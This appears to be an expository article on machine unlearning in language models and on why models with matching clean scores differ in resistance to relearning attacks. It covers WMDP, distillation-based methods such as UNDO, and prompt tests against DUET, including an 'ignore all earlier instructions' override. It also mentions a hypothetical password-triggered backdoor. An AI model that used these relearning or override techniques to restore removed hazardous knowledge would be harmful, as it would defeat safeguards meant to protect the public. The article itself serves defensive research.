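# Unlearned language models with matching clean scores but different tamper resistance

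## What is measured before and after an attack on an unlearned model

Machine unlearning alters a trained language model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Two unlearned models can score the same on tests of the lost knowledge and of general ability, yet one may regain the knowledge within a few dozen steps of further training while the other takes hundreds.

Privacy law drove much of the early work on unlearning. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites European and Californian rules that let people demand the deletion of their data, and notes that retraining a model from scratch without that data is usually too expensive. Developers therefore fine-tune the finished model, training it briefly on a small, chosen dataset. Researchers later used the same methods to try to remove knowledge useful for weapons. For that purpose, it matters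 a good deal whether the forgetting lasts, especially in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

### The scores before an attack

An unlearning experiment starts with two sets of examples. The forget set represents the knowledge that developers want the model to lose, and the retain set represents what they want it to keep. In privacy work, the two sets together make up the training data. In work on dangerous capabilities, they are curated samples that need not be subsets of the training data (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*). The model before unlearning is called the reference model. To judge whether the knowledge is really absent, researchers usually compare the unlearned model with an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted material.

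The common test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) commissioned specialists to write multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would help attackers, so WMDP covers precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, and a fall in the score is used as a proxy for a fall in the hazard. The team had some evidence for this proxy, because the two models it tested scored about as well on the public questions as on 122 biosecurity questions it had withheld as too sensitive, both before and after unlearning. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions.

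Unlearning can also damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. Experimenters check for this with general tests, usually MMLU, and call the result utility. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Many of the questions come from practice material for examinations such as those for medical licences.

A model's clean scores are its forget score and its utility, measured before anyone tampers with it. In a version of the WMDP paper with a 4,157-question benchmark, Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method named CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU.

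Both tests offer four answers to each question, so random guessing earns 25%. A model without the knowledge can do a little better by exploiting the wording of the choices. A model that barely fails to produce its answers and a model with no trace of the subject both score near 25%, so the clean forget score cannot distinguish them, even after further unlearning.

### How unlearning lowers the forget score

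Four methods recur in the experiments. Each fine-tunes the model to reduce a loss, which usually has one term that worsens performance on the forget set and another that preserves performance on the retain set.

Gradient Difference, or GradDiff, minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain,

where both terms are the ordinary cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token. The minus sign turns training on the forget set into its opposite, and the model gets steadily worse at predicting that text. MaxEnt, short for maximising entropy, minimises

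L = L_uniform + L_retain.

Its first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's predictions on forget text are from a uniform distribution. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability.

RMU, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the activations inside the network instead of the outputs:

L = L_misdirect + L_preserve.

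The first term is computed on forget text and is the squared distance ‖h − c·u‖², where h is the activation at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c is a scaling factor. The second term is computed on retain text and penalises any departure from the original activations.

Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, repairs a fault in plain gradient ascent, which is the forget half of GradDiff used alone. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so ascent never finishes. Zhang and colleagues show that an example the model has already forgotten goes on pulling at the weights with undiminished force, until the model produces gibberish. They replace the ascent term with

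L_NPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + r^β)], with r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

where E is the average over the forget set, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer y to a prompt x, π_ref is the same probability in the reference model, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient of ordinary ascent multiplied by a weight, 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the weight is 1. With β = 1, an answer that has sunk to a tenth of its original probability has a weight of only 0.18, and the pull fades as forgetting proceeds. When β approaches zero the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent again. In practice Zhang and colleagues get their best results by adding a retain term.

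None of these losses includes a term for what happens if someone trains the model further. They reward the right outputs or activations on the forget set, which many different weight settings can produce.

### The attack

A relearning attack is fine-tuning meant to recover forgotten knowledge. Lee and colleagues use a fairly severe one. In one experiment, the model has unlearned Korean and the attacker has about eight million tokens of Korean text. The attacker trains the model on this text for 500 steps and, every five steps, measures how well it predicts Korean text that was not used in the attack. Lee and colleagues run this attack from the start at each of ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. At every checkpoint, they plot the result from whichever learning rate has recovered the most by then, so the curve shows the worst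 case over all ten runs.

Testing with a single learning rate can make a weak defence look strong. RepNoise is a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult by adding noise to a model's harmful representations. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned a model supplied by the method's developers, trying many learning rates and training lengths. They reached an accuracy as good as they got by fine-tuning the unprotected original. Tamper resistance, meaning how little forgotten knowledge returns when someone alters a model's weights or activations, can therefore be measured only against a stated attack.

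Benign fine-tuning adapts an unlearned model to an unrelated job, with no forgotten material in the training set and no intent to recover it. The knowledge may come back anyway, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of current methods. Benign fine-tuning is a weaker attack than training on the forget set, but its results are easier to interpret because unrelated data cannot have taught the model the missing facts. A LessWrong post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, uses it as one of several probes. Another probe deletes a direction from the model's internal representations, which raised benchmark accuracy for some unlearning methods but gave no confirmed recovery for GradDiff.

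### The recovery fraction, and why the curve matters

Raw accuracy after an attack is hard to compare across models that began at different heights. The recovery fraction R expresses it as the share of the lost accuracy that the attack restores:

R = (A_after − A_clean) / (A_original − A_clean).

A_original is the reference model's accuracy on the forget test. A_clean and A_after are the unlearned model's accuracy on the same test before and after the attack. R is 0 if the attack restores none of the lost accuracy and 1 if it restores all of it.

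Take an invented pair, P and Q. Both descend from a reference model that scores 65% on WMDP, and after unlearning both score 27% there and 57% on MMLU. The same attack then gives these results:

| Fine-tuning steps | P: accuracy | P: R | Q: accuracy | Q: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0 | 27% | 0 |
| 20 | 52% | 0.66 | 29% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 60% | 0.87 | 41% | 0.37 |
| 500 | 61% | 0.89 | 60% | 0.87 |

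The full curve shows that breaking Q takes many times more training than breaking P, but that Q does eventually break. An experimenter who looked only at step 500 would report that P and Q are equally fragile, and one who stopped at step 20 would report that the attack barely affects Q. The stopping point also changes comparisons between real methods. Lee and colleagues tested a range of methods before any attack, after 40 steps and after 500. GradDiff and MaxEnt looked good at the start but deteriorated rapidly, and methods designed for robustness also became markedly worse under the stronger attacks.

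A second reason to distrust a late end point is that any capable model, including one that never had the knowledge, learns the contents of the forget set if given enough of its text. Comparing how fast models learn is therefore more useful. Unlearning has removed the knowledge if the unlearned model learns it no faster than a model that never had it. If the unlearned model learns it faster, the knowledge was only suppressed, meaning that the outputs no longer show it but the weights still make it quick to recover.

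### Telling recovery from new learning

An oracle would supply the baseline for that comparison, but usually nobody has one for a large pretrained model. Deeb and Roger call the missing baseline the main problem with measuring relearning time, because the number of steps a model takes to regain its accuracy doesn't alone show whether the information was hidden or gone. Feng, Xu and colleagues make a related criticism in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model during the test.

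Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by attacking with some of the unlearned facts and testing on others. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and split them at random into two groups, T and V. The developer unlearns both groups, the attacker fine-tunes on T alone, and the examiner asks only about V. Since no V fact appears in the attack, accuracy on V well above the floor must come from information the weights still held after unlearning. Training on T works as an attack because it undoes the model's general disposition to withhold answers of this kind, which also covered V.

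Formally, let Y be the answer to a question that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero. This means that if the organization had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. In practice, the test uses accuracy on V as a proxy for this mutual information.

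Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and four sets of facts. Three sets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little overlap, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates and skill questions, which kept 785 of the 3,260 questions. The fourth paired random names with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. In each case T had 628 questions and V had 157. To check for leakage, they took a model that had never seen these birth years and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

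In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered retain accuracy by no more than 5%. The attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on all three sets of pretrained facts. They also attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of what it had lost. Li and colleagues had reported that linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, performed little better than chance on their CUT models, and took this as a sign that the method did more than hide the knowledge. The attack results showed that failed probes are poor evidence about what fine-tuning can recover.

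Deeb and Roger's 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. Unlike R, it does not subtract the starting level. On that measure, the invented model Q would score 45% after 20 steps (29/65, if the attack leaves the original model at 65%), although its R is 0.05. The finding still holds when converted to R. If the reference model scores 65%, a ratio of 88% means an accuracy of about 57%, and with a clean score of 27%, R is about 0.8.

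The results for the birthdays dataset were different. The attack seemed to recover the information in the first version of the dataset, but a reviewer's question revealed that some names appeared twice with different dates. With the corrected data, the ratio stayed below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU. In a post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger concludes that facts added by fine-tuning probably make unlearning look more reliable than it is, but acknowledges that this conclusion is based on one dataset.

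Later methods have done better on the same kind of test, so the 2024 figure describes particular methods rather than unlearning in general. Xiao and colleagues kept the 80/20 split between T and V and tested Llama-3.1-8B, whose original accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 57.6%. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and the attack raised it back to 54.6%, an R of 0.90. With their strongest combination of methods, accuracy was 25.9% before the attack and 31.6% after it, an R of 0.18.

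Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Deeb and Roger concede, training on T might never expose V if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network. They tried to build a hard case, a model that hid some people's birthdays while still giving others. The attack quickly raised its forget accuracy from 35% to 83%, so selective hiding alone did not defeat the method. Roger's post raises a more worrying possibility, a model that resists every fine-tuning attack but answers when the prompt contains a secret password. Such a model would pass the test even though the information was still in its weights.

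A commenter on the post objected that the test might be too strict. Perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a hole of exactly that shape, which a little related data would quickly fill. Roger replied that if the hole can so easily be turned back into the knowledge, the removal gives little assurance against someone who wants it. That seems right for tamper resistance, whether or not the hole itself counts as knowledge.

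### What a matched pair can show

A matched pair is two models with nearly equal clean scores that go through the same attack. If their recovery clearly differs, that one pair is enough to show that clean scores do not determine tamper resistance.

"Nearly equal" and "clearly" both depend on the size of the test. With 157 questions and two runs, Deeb and Roger estimated an uncertainty of up to about 5.5 percentage points in their accuracies, so scores of 27% and 31% may well reflect the same underlying accuracy. The models being compared must also face the same attack, including the same search over learning rates, because a defence can change the learning rate at which a model is most vulnerable.

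Comparing the pair doesn't establish why one model recovers more than the other, because the two may differ in their loss, training data, starting weights, how long unlearning lasted and how far it moved the weights. Changing only one factor would isolate its effect, but the clean scores may then no longer match. Xiao and colleagues ran such a comparison on the cybersecurity questions, using one method and varying only which 32 directions of the model's internal representations the unlearning loss ignored. Ignoring the directions with the most variation gave a forget score of 25.9% before the attack and 31.6% after it, while ignoring 32 random directions gave 19.9% and 37.6%. MMLU stayed within half a point. The model that seemed to have forgotten more also recovered more, and since only the ignored directions varied, this suggests that the choice of directions was the reason. But the two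 models are not a matched pair, because their forget scores start six points apart. The second model's 19.9% is also below the score expected from guessing, so it could regain its first five points without knowing any of the answers.

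## Two students trained to copy the same oracle

Lee and colleagues trained two networks to copy the outputs of one oracle. The networks had the same architecture, training text and settings, and differed only in their starting weights. This came close to changing a single factor while keeping the clean scores matched.

### The reference model, the oracle and the students

In the main setting, the models have about 100 million parameters and use a scaled-down version of Gemma 2, an open architecture from Google. Lee and colleagues pretrained the reference model on one billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the oracle on one billion tokens of English alone. The aim is therefore to forget Korean while keeping English. The score is the cross-entropy loss on 500,000 held-out tokens in each language, and a lower loss means better prediction. The reference model scores 4.94 on English and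 3.47 on Korean, but the two scores can't be compared with each other because the tokeniser cuts the languages into pieces of different sizes.

In a second setting, the models have about 300 million parameters and must forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A quarter of the training text is arithmetic and the rest is English. The arithmetic is equations and template-based word problems, with numbers up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division. The oracle's training text replaces the multiplication and division with more English. The reference model correctly answers 87.5% of the addition and subtraction questions and 86.75% of the multiplication and division questions.

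Lee and colleagues then used distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher here is the oracle, and the student's weights θ minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

L(θ) = E_x [ Σ_v p_oracle(v|x) · log( p_oracle(v|x) / p_θ(v|x) ) ].

Here x is a stretch of text, v runs over every token that could come next, and E_x is the average over the training text. The loss is zero only if the student gives every possible next token the same probability as the oracle. Half of the text was Korean, so the students learned to copy the oracle's poor predictions about Korean as well as its better ones about English. The arithmetic students likewise trained on all four operations.

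One student started from the weights of the reference model and the other from random weights. Both trained for far longer than unlearning usually takes. In the language setting, each made a full pass through the distillation text. In arithmetic, each trained for 1,000 steps, as many as the reference model's whole pretraining, and at a higher peak learning rate. In the same study, GradDiff and MaxEnt were applied to these reference models for 100 steps for Korean and 10 for arithmetic. The distillation loss fell towards zero for both students in both settings.

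### Relearning after the match

Lee and colleagues next ran their 500-step relearning attack on the two students and the oracle, again searching over learning rates. The Korean attack text amounted to less than 1% of the Korean in the reference model's pretraining. The arithmetic attack used about two million tokens, with one part multiplication and division to three parts English.

The student started from the reference weights relearned quickly in both settings. The random student and the oracle relearned slowly, at nearly the same speed. This held at every learning rate and in the worst case across them, so the choice of learning rate cannot explain the gap.

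Lee and colleagues show the gap only as curves, but in a discussion of the work they mention that even the oracle, the baseline, reaches 50% in arithmetic under this attack. If the oracle started near zero, it covered about 58% of the distance to the reference model's 86.75%, although it had no knowledge of multiplication or division to recover. A recovery fraction of 0.58 in an unlearned model would therefore not be evidence of hidden knowledge in this setting.

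The random student shows that distillation does not by itself leave a network easy to retrain. It went through the same distillation as the other student but resisted the attack about as well as the oracle.

The starting weights differ in more than Korean, though. The student that started from the reference model's weights had already been through a pretraining run, so it had more training in total than the random student. Perhaps extra training makes a network quicker to learn any new language. Training another student to copy the English oracle, starting from a model of English and Finnish, would help to separate the two effects. The experiment includes no such student, so it is unclear how much of the speed comes from earlier training on Korean in particular. Either way, two models with nearly the same outputs differed in resistance.

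### How close the outputs really are

A near-zero loss is an average over many predictions, so it can hide differences in the forgotten domain. Suppose the oracle gives the correct next token in a Korean sentence a probability of 0.1%, the student gives it 1%, and both divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The KL divergence at that position is only about 0.007 nats (natural-log units), but the cross-entropy loss on the correct token is 6.9 for the oracle and 4.6 for the student. In arithmetic the average could hide even more, because only about one training example in eight concerns multiplication or division.

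If the student leaked this much throughout its Korean predictions, the leak would show up on the Korean test before the attack. Lee and colleagues describe the initial differences in behaviour as minimal, so a leak of that size is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

The match might also fail on text unlike the distillation data. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) reports such failures in nine small open models, which were taught made-up facts and then put through several unlearning methods. The comparison was a matching oracle trained on the same text without the facts to be forgotten. Some unlearned models closely matched this oracle on the phrasings used in training. On reworded versions of the facts, however, their loss was 2.82 nats below the level expected of a model that had never learned them, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability.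 One of the methods resembled oracle matching, in that it minimised the KL divergence from a model without the facts. A test with new phrasings rejected between 77% and 87% of the candidates from this method and two others that train on outputs, because they retained the facts.

This is a serious objection to any claim that the two students behave identically on every input. It is weaker for Korean, where the students copied the oracle on a vast range of ordinary text. They made only one pass through that text, so the loss at each step measured how well they copied the oracle on passages they had not yet trained on. The arithmetic match is easier to doubt because its word problems come from templates, and a multiplication question in unfamiliar wording might reveal a difference between the two students before any attack.

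Equality on every input would be too strict a standard, because even two oracles would not meet it. When Yang and Yeung retrained their references independently, the loss on individual facts shifted by as much as 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that two models' outputs can agree closely across a broad sample of text, including text from the forgotten domain, even though the models relearn at very different speeds. It does not show that every possible test of outputs would miss the difference.

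Mathematical work gives some reason to expect that models with similar outputs can have different internals. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for a certain class of models, that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar internal representations. Models in this class compute an embedding vector from the input and compare it with a stored unembedding vector for each possible output. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives an example of two such models with equal embeddings and a KL divergence of about 0.002, but whose unembeddings are dissimilar even after allowing for linear transformations. Making the vectors longer can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. These results show that the students' internals could differ, but they do not concern relearning, so evidence that the difference matters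 has to come from the attack.

### Small models and broad skills

The models are small and weak even for their size. The reference model's loss of 4.94 on English means that, on average, it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 140 equally likely tokens. Its pretraining was also unusual, since half of it went to the capability it later had to lose. Dangerous biology makes up a far smaller share of an ordinary pretraining corpus, and much less of a network may depend on it.

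None of this changes the finding that models with matching outputs can differ in tamper resistance. The experiment doesn't predict how large the difference would be in a model with a hundred times as many parameters. Deeb and Roger's finding of fast recovery in a model with eight billion parameters is consistent with low resistance in larger models, but they had no oracle for their unlearned models to match.

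Korean is also a broad skill, whereas much of the concern about dangerous knowledge is about particular facts. Practice on some Korean sentences helps with others, so the oracle can improve substantially on the held-out test during the attack. It could not learn an unguessable fact that the attack text leaves out. A test on such facts, with the split that Deeb and Roger used, might show an even larger gap between the two students, because the oracle and the random student would keep scoring near the minimum.

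The gap might also shrink. Lee and colleagues suggest that factual recall is often stored in specific parts of a network, while broader capabilities are spread across the weights. If so, a long distillation might overwrite an isolated fact more thoroughly than it overwrites a language. The experiment can't show which of these possibilities is correct.

Lee and colleagues present arithmetic as a capability, but their arithmetic setting is somewhat like a test of facts. With numbers from 1 to 20 there are only 400 multiplications to learn, and a network of 300 million parameters could memorise them. The same gap appeared in this setting, which is some evidence that it isn't limited to languages. The attack covers the same small multiplication table as the test, so much of what the models regain could be new learning, but the comparison with the oracle allows for this.

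### Inherited structure and shared initialisation

The attack shows that something in the reference weights makes Korean quicker to learn. Lee and colleagues conclude that training can change a model's behaviour drastically while leaving its underlying capabilities intact, but the data don't establish "intact", because a partly damaged capability could have the same effect. Their phrase elsewhere, "path-dependent inductive biases", fits the measurement better. It means that how a network reached its present outputs affects what it will learn easily next.

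Bruce Lee, the first author, later argued that pretraining produces weights that are useful for prediction and support many behaviours at once, rather than storing capabilities as separate parts. In his account, fine-tuning hides Korean in the easiest way, by cutting the link between Korean input and good predictions while leaving most of the underlying structure in place. The attack only has to restore that link. The random student never built the structure, so it must learn Korean from the beginning.

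The difference in speed is a measurement, and it is reasonable to infer that the student inherited something useful from the reference weights. The broken link is conjecture, because the experiment did not examine what the weights of either student compute. Lee says he has no formal argument that fine-tuning must leave the structure in place. (How far unlearning moves the weights is a separate measurement, which other researchers have used to predict relearning.)

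His suspicion that no low-compute method applied after pretraining will ever be robust is even more speculative. The oracle-matched student does show that training a model only to match outputs is not enough to make it robust, even when the target is nearly perfect. But methods with other losses might still work. Xiao and colleagues kept recovery low with one, though under a different attack.

Lee also draws on research into subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats produced sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats as well. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different initial weights, and Lee takes this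 as a complementary explanation of why a fresh student does not inherit hidden capabilities.

A linear approximation shows why shared weights could matter. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the student's outputs on some set of inputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step on the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is proportional to the learning rate. The inner product of that step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the student never moves against the direction of the teacher's change, even when the inputs have no connection with the trait. If the two models start from unrelated weights, Δ is no longer small and the argument doesn't apply.

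The argument shows that transfer should occur in one case. It doesn't rule out transfer in other cases, and newer experiments have found it in such cases. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave teachers a preference for a particular animal and measured how much more probability their students gave to that animal than control students did. Among Pythia models (a family of small open models) trained on number sequences, 97% of students built from the teacher's own base model exceeded every control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the initialisation and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Shared weights made transfer much stronger in these experiments but were not necessary.

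In another set of experiments, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full output probabilities, as in oracle matching, but on text the students had generated themselves. The preference passed to every student in all four combinations of shared and different initialisation and data. Students built from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. The claim that hidden traits pass only between models with a shared initialisation therefore no longer holds as a general rule.

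The random student's slow relearning does not depend on that rule. Its teacher, the oracle, was never trained on Korean, so it had no hidden Korean to pass on, whether or not the two models shared an initialisation. The rule matters when the teacher is an unlearned model that still has the unwanted capability in suppressed form. Even then, the new results are only a warning, because Tang and colleagues studied preferences that their teachers openly expressed, and a preference for bears is much less to transmit than a language.

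## Distilling an unlearned model into a new network

A developer who had an oracle could simply release it, so distilling one into a new network has little practical use. Unlearned models are much easier to make, so Lee and colleagues repeated the distillation with an unlearned model as the teacher. This teacher had once learned Korean or multiplication and could quickly relearn it. They tested whether a student that started from random weights and learned to match the teacher's outputs would also relearn the skill quickly.

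### Suppressing first, then distilling

Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, first applies GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to the reference model. Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each unlearning method and kept the one that best balanced forgetting with retained ability. A randomly initialised network with the same architecture then learns to copy the suppressed model's output probabilities on the pretraining text, for as many steps as pretraining took. This text still includes the Korean documents, or the multiplication and division, which don't need to be labelled.

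The loss itself suggests why the capability should not come through. Let z_v be the student's logit for token v, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. At one position in the text, the derivative of the KL divergence is

∂L/∂z_v = p_student(v|x) − p_teacher(v|x),

so the student responds only to the teacher's probabilities, never to the text's actual next token. After MaxEnt, the teacher's loss on Korean is 12.38. Gemma's tokeniser has about 256,000 tokens, and giving them all equal probability would produce a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45. Nearly every Korean passage therefore pushes the student towards the same flat distribution. The student must learn to recognise Korean, but it gets almost no information about how a Korean sentence continues.

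GradDiff raised the Korean loss further, to above 30 at every learning rate, so the correct token got far less probability than a blind guess would give it. Neither method did much harm to English, where the reference model's loss of 4.94 rose to 4.99 with MaxEnt and to at most 5.08 with GradDiff.

Lee and colleagues then ran their 500-step attack on the suppressed teachers, their students and the oracle, which represents perfect filtering of the pretraining data. In both domains the teachers relearned quickly and the students much more slowly. Some students relearned almost as slowly as the oracle. The students also resisted relearning better than their teachers when Lee and colleagues averaged over learning rates instead of taking the worst case. They publish these results as curves, without a table of scores, so the gap can't be compared exactly with a recovery fraction from another experiment.

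A student closely matches its teacher because it trains only to reproduce the teacher's outputs. It matches the filtered model less well. MaxEnt drives Korean predictions towards uniformity, and GradDiff makes them worse than uniform, but nothing in English pretraining pushes the filtered model to either level. The student may therefore spend part of its early relearning undoing predictions that the filtered model never made. The comparison with the teacher doesn't have this problem, and it is the one that shows a difference in tamper resistance between models with similar scores.

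### What a weak teacher passes on

RMU in arithmetic was the exception. Its student resisted better than the RMU teacher, but the improvement was smaller than with the other methods. The RMU teacher was also the weakest. It kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division questions, while the MaxEnt teacher kept 80% and answered 1.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation's success depends on how well the teacher separates the two capabilities.

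Their explanation fits the derivative above. If the teacher still gives correct products some extra probability, the student trains towards those probabilities too, and does so repeatedly over a full pretraining run. The evidence is thin, however, because the method and the quality of the teacher changed together. RMU was also a poor teacher for Korean. Its lowest learning rate raised the English loss to 5.46 and the Korean loss only to 7.27, yet Lee and colleagues single out only the arithmetic student as weaker. A better test would hold the method fixed. Besides the MaxEnt model they used, their search already produced another that scored 86% on the retained operations and 12.75% on the forgotten ones. Distilling both would show how much a teacher's leftover ability on the forgotten operations weakens the student.

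A teacher can also pass on unwanted knowledge through text that doesn't mention it. In a discussion of the work, Lee and colleagues imagine a developer who wants a model to forget that a company has a data centre in one city. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions it, but keeps a sentence about the company's data centre in a second city. A teacher that knows both locations will give both cities a high probability where that sentence names the city, and the student will learn about both. Something similar happened in a preliminary experiment on simple stories, where Lee and colleagues removed the forget examples from the distillation text instead of changing the teacher's predictions. The student still performed well on the material it was meant to forget. Removing the examples did work for Korean, which seldom appears in the same context as English.

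Fabien Roger, whose work with Deeb supplied the split test for recovered facts, doubted that unlearning adds much here. He argued that an RMU model behaves roughly like a program that outputs noise when it detects harmful text and otherwise leaves the original model's predictions unchanged. Distilling it would then amount to filtering with a hidden classifier, and a developer could train an explicit one on the same small set of labels. Lee and colleagues replied that small changes in the teacher's predictions on harmless text could matter, but they had not tested this. Roger was about 60% confident in his view. If he is right, the resistance comes from the fresh weights and the missing information, and the unlearning method matters mainly for how accurately it detects the unwanted material.

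### Distilling into the old weights

Other researchers use the word "distillation" for methods that don't create a new network. In *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026), the teacher is a model with a hidden instruction in its prompt, for example to act as if it had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The student starts as an exact copy of the same model without the instruction, and training adjusts its logits for the first token of each answer to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits.

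DUET has good clean scores on Zephyr-7B, where it lowered accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 29.4% while MMLU rose from 58.1% to 60.6%. The Harry Potter version needed only 100 questions about the books and a similar amount of retain data, about 2,200 tokens in total.

Zhong and colleagues describe DUET as robust, but they test it only with prompts. In one test, the prompt tells the model to ignore all earlier instructions. On 500 Harry Potter questions, this raised the prompted teacher's overlap with the correct answers from 4.5 to 37.6 on a 100-point scale, nearly the level of the original model. DUET's score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. A second test replaces the questions with passages for the model to continue. In a third, they disguised questions as academic research or fan fiction, and the answers revealed the forbidden information 35.6% of the time. None of these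 tests involves fine-tuning, so DUET's tamper resistance is unknown. The oracle-matched student gives some reason to expect low resistance, since it also started from weights that had the knowledge.

Zhong and colleagues add some evidence that a weak teacher makes a worse student, at least before any attack. When they replaced the prompted teacher with a model damaged by gradient ascent, the student's score on retained questions fell from 78.3 to 42.9, and its score on forgotten ones rose from 4.3 to 17.4.

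*Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses distillation in a similar way. In its basic version, two auxiliary models steer the target model whenever it generates text. To avoid running all three, a further step trains the target model to reproduce the steered outputs by itself. This reduces the compute needed to generate text, but the student starts from the target model's existing weights, so it is not a new network.

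### Damaging part of the weights

Unlearn-and-Distill takes as many training steps as pretraining, so it saves labels but hardly any computation. Lee and colleagues looked for something between the old weights and a new network. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N.

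α is between 0 and 1 and sets how far every weight shrinks. N is random noise from Xavier initialisation, a standard method for setting a network's starting weights, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = β = 1 the network is randomly initialised again.

Take α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the values that Lee and colleagues used to compare UNDO with other methods. Suppose that one weight is 0.050 and its noise draw is −0.040. The new weight is

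0.4 × 0.050 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.040) = 0.0200 − 0.0024 = 0.0176.

The weight has lost about two thirds of its size, almost entirely through shrinking. With β = 1 the noise term would be −0.0240, and the weight would end up at −0.0040, with its sign reversed.

The undamaged suppressed model then serves as the teacher for the damaged copy. Distillation stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's retain performance or has trained on all the pretraining data once. Clean scores can therefore differ somewhat. The MaxEnt teacher for arithmetic scores 79.5% on addition and subtraction, so its student may stop at about 75.5%, roughly 12 points below the original reference model.

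To place UNDO between ordinary unlearning and perfect filtering, Lee and colleagues define robustness as

(P_UNDO − P_unlearn) / (P_filter − P_unlearn),

where each P is a model's performance on the forgotten domain under attack. The result is 0 if UNDO does no better than unlearning alone and 1 if it resists as well as the filtered model. Suppose the attack takes the unlearned model to 80% on multiplication and division, the UNDO model to 65% and the filtered model to 50%. Robustness is then (65 − 80)/(50 − 80), or 0.5. This does not mean that half of the knowledge has gone. Unlike the recovery fraction, the measure makes allowance for how much a model without the knowledge learns during the attack.

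Robustness rose with α in both settings, but so did the amount of retraining needed to repair the model. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. Lee and colleagues also combined four values of α with four values of β in the language setting and found that α had a much larger effect. Noise helped somewhat at α = 0.1, but a β of 0.05 or 0.1 generally worked as well as a β of 1. Resistance therefore seems to come mainly from shrinking the weights and the long retraining that follows, with a small contribution from the noise.

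At α = 0.6, UNDO withstood attacks of every strength better than the other unlearning methods tested, including sharpness-aware training, RepNoise and UNDIAL. UNDIAL also uses distillation but does not damage the whole network first, so its weaker result fits the idea that copying outputs is not enough to make a model tamper-resistant.

Lee and colleagues' strongest claim for UNDO is that it can match the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. It needs fewer labels because a filter has to judge every document, while unlearning needs only a small sample. The compute saving assumes that the developer has already trained the reference model, since UNDO comes on top of that first pretraining. The 60–80% figure is also a ratio of training steps, and a distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one because the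 teacher has to process the text too. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third. With equal batches, 60–80% of the steps would then take 80–107% of the computation.

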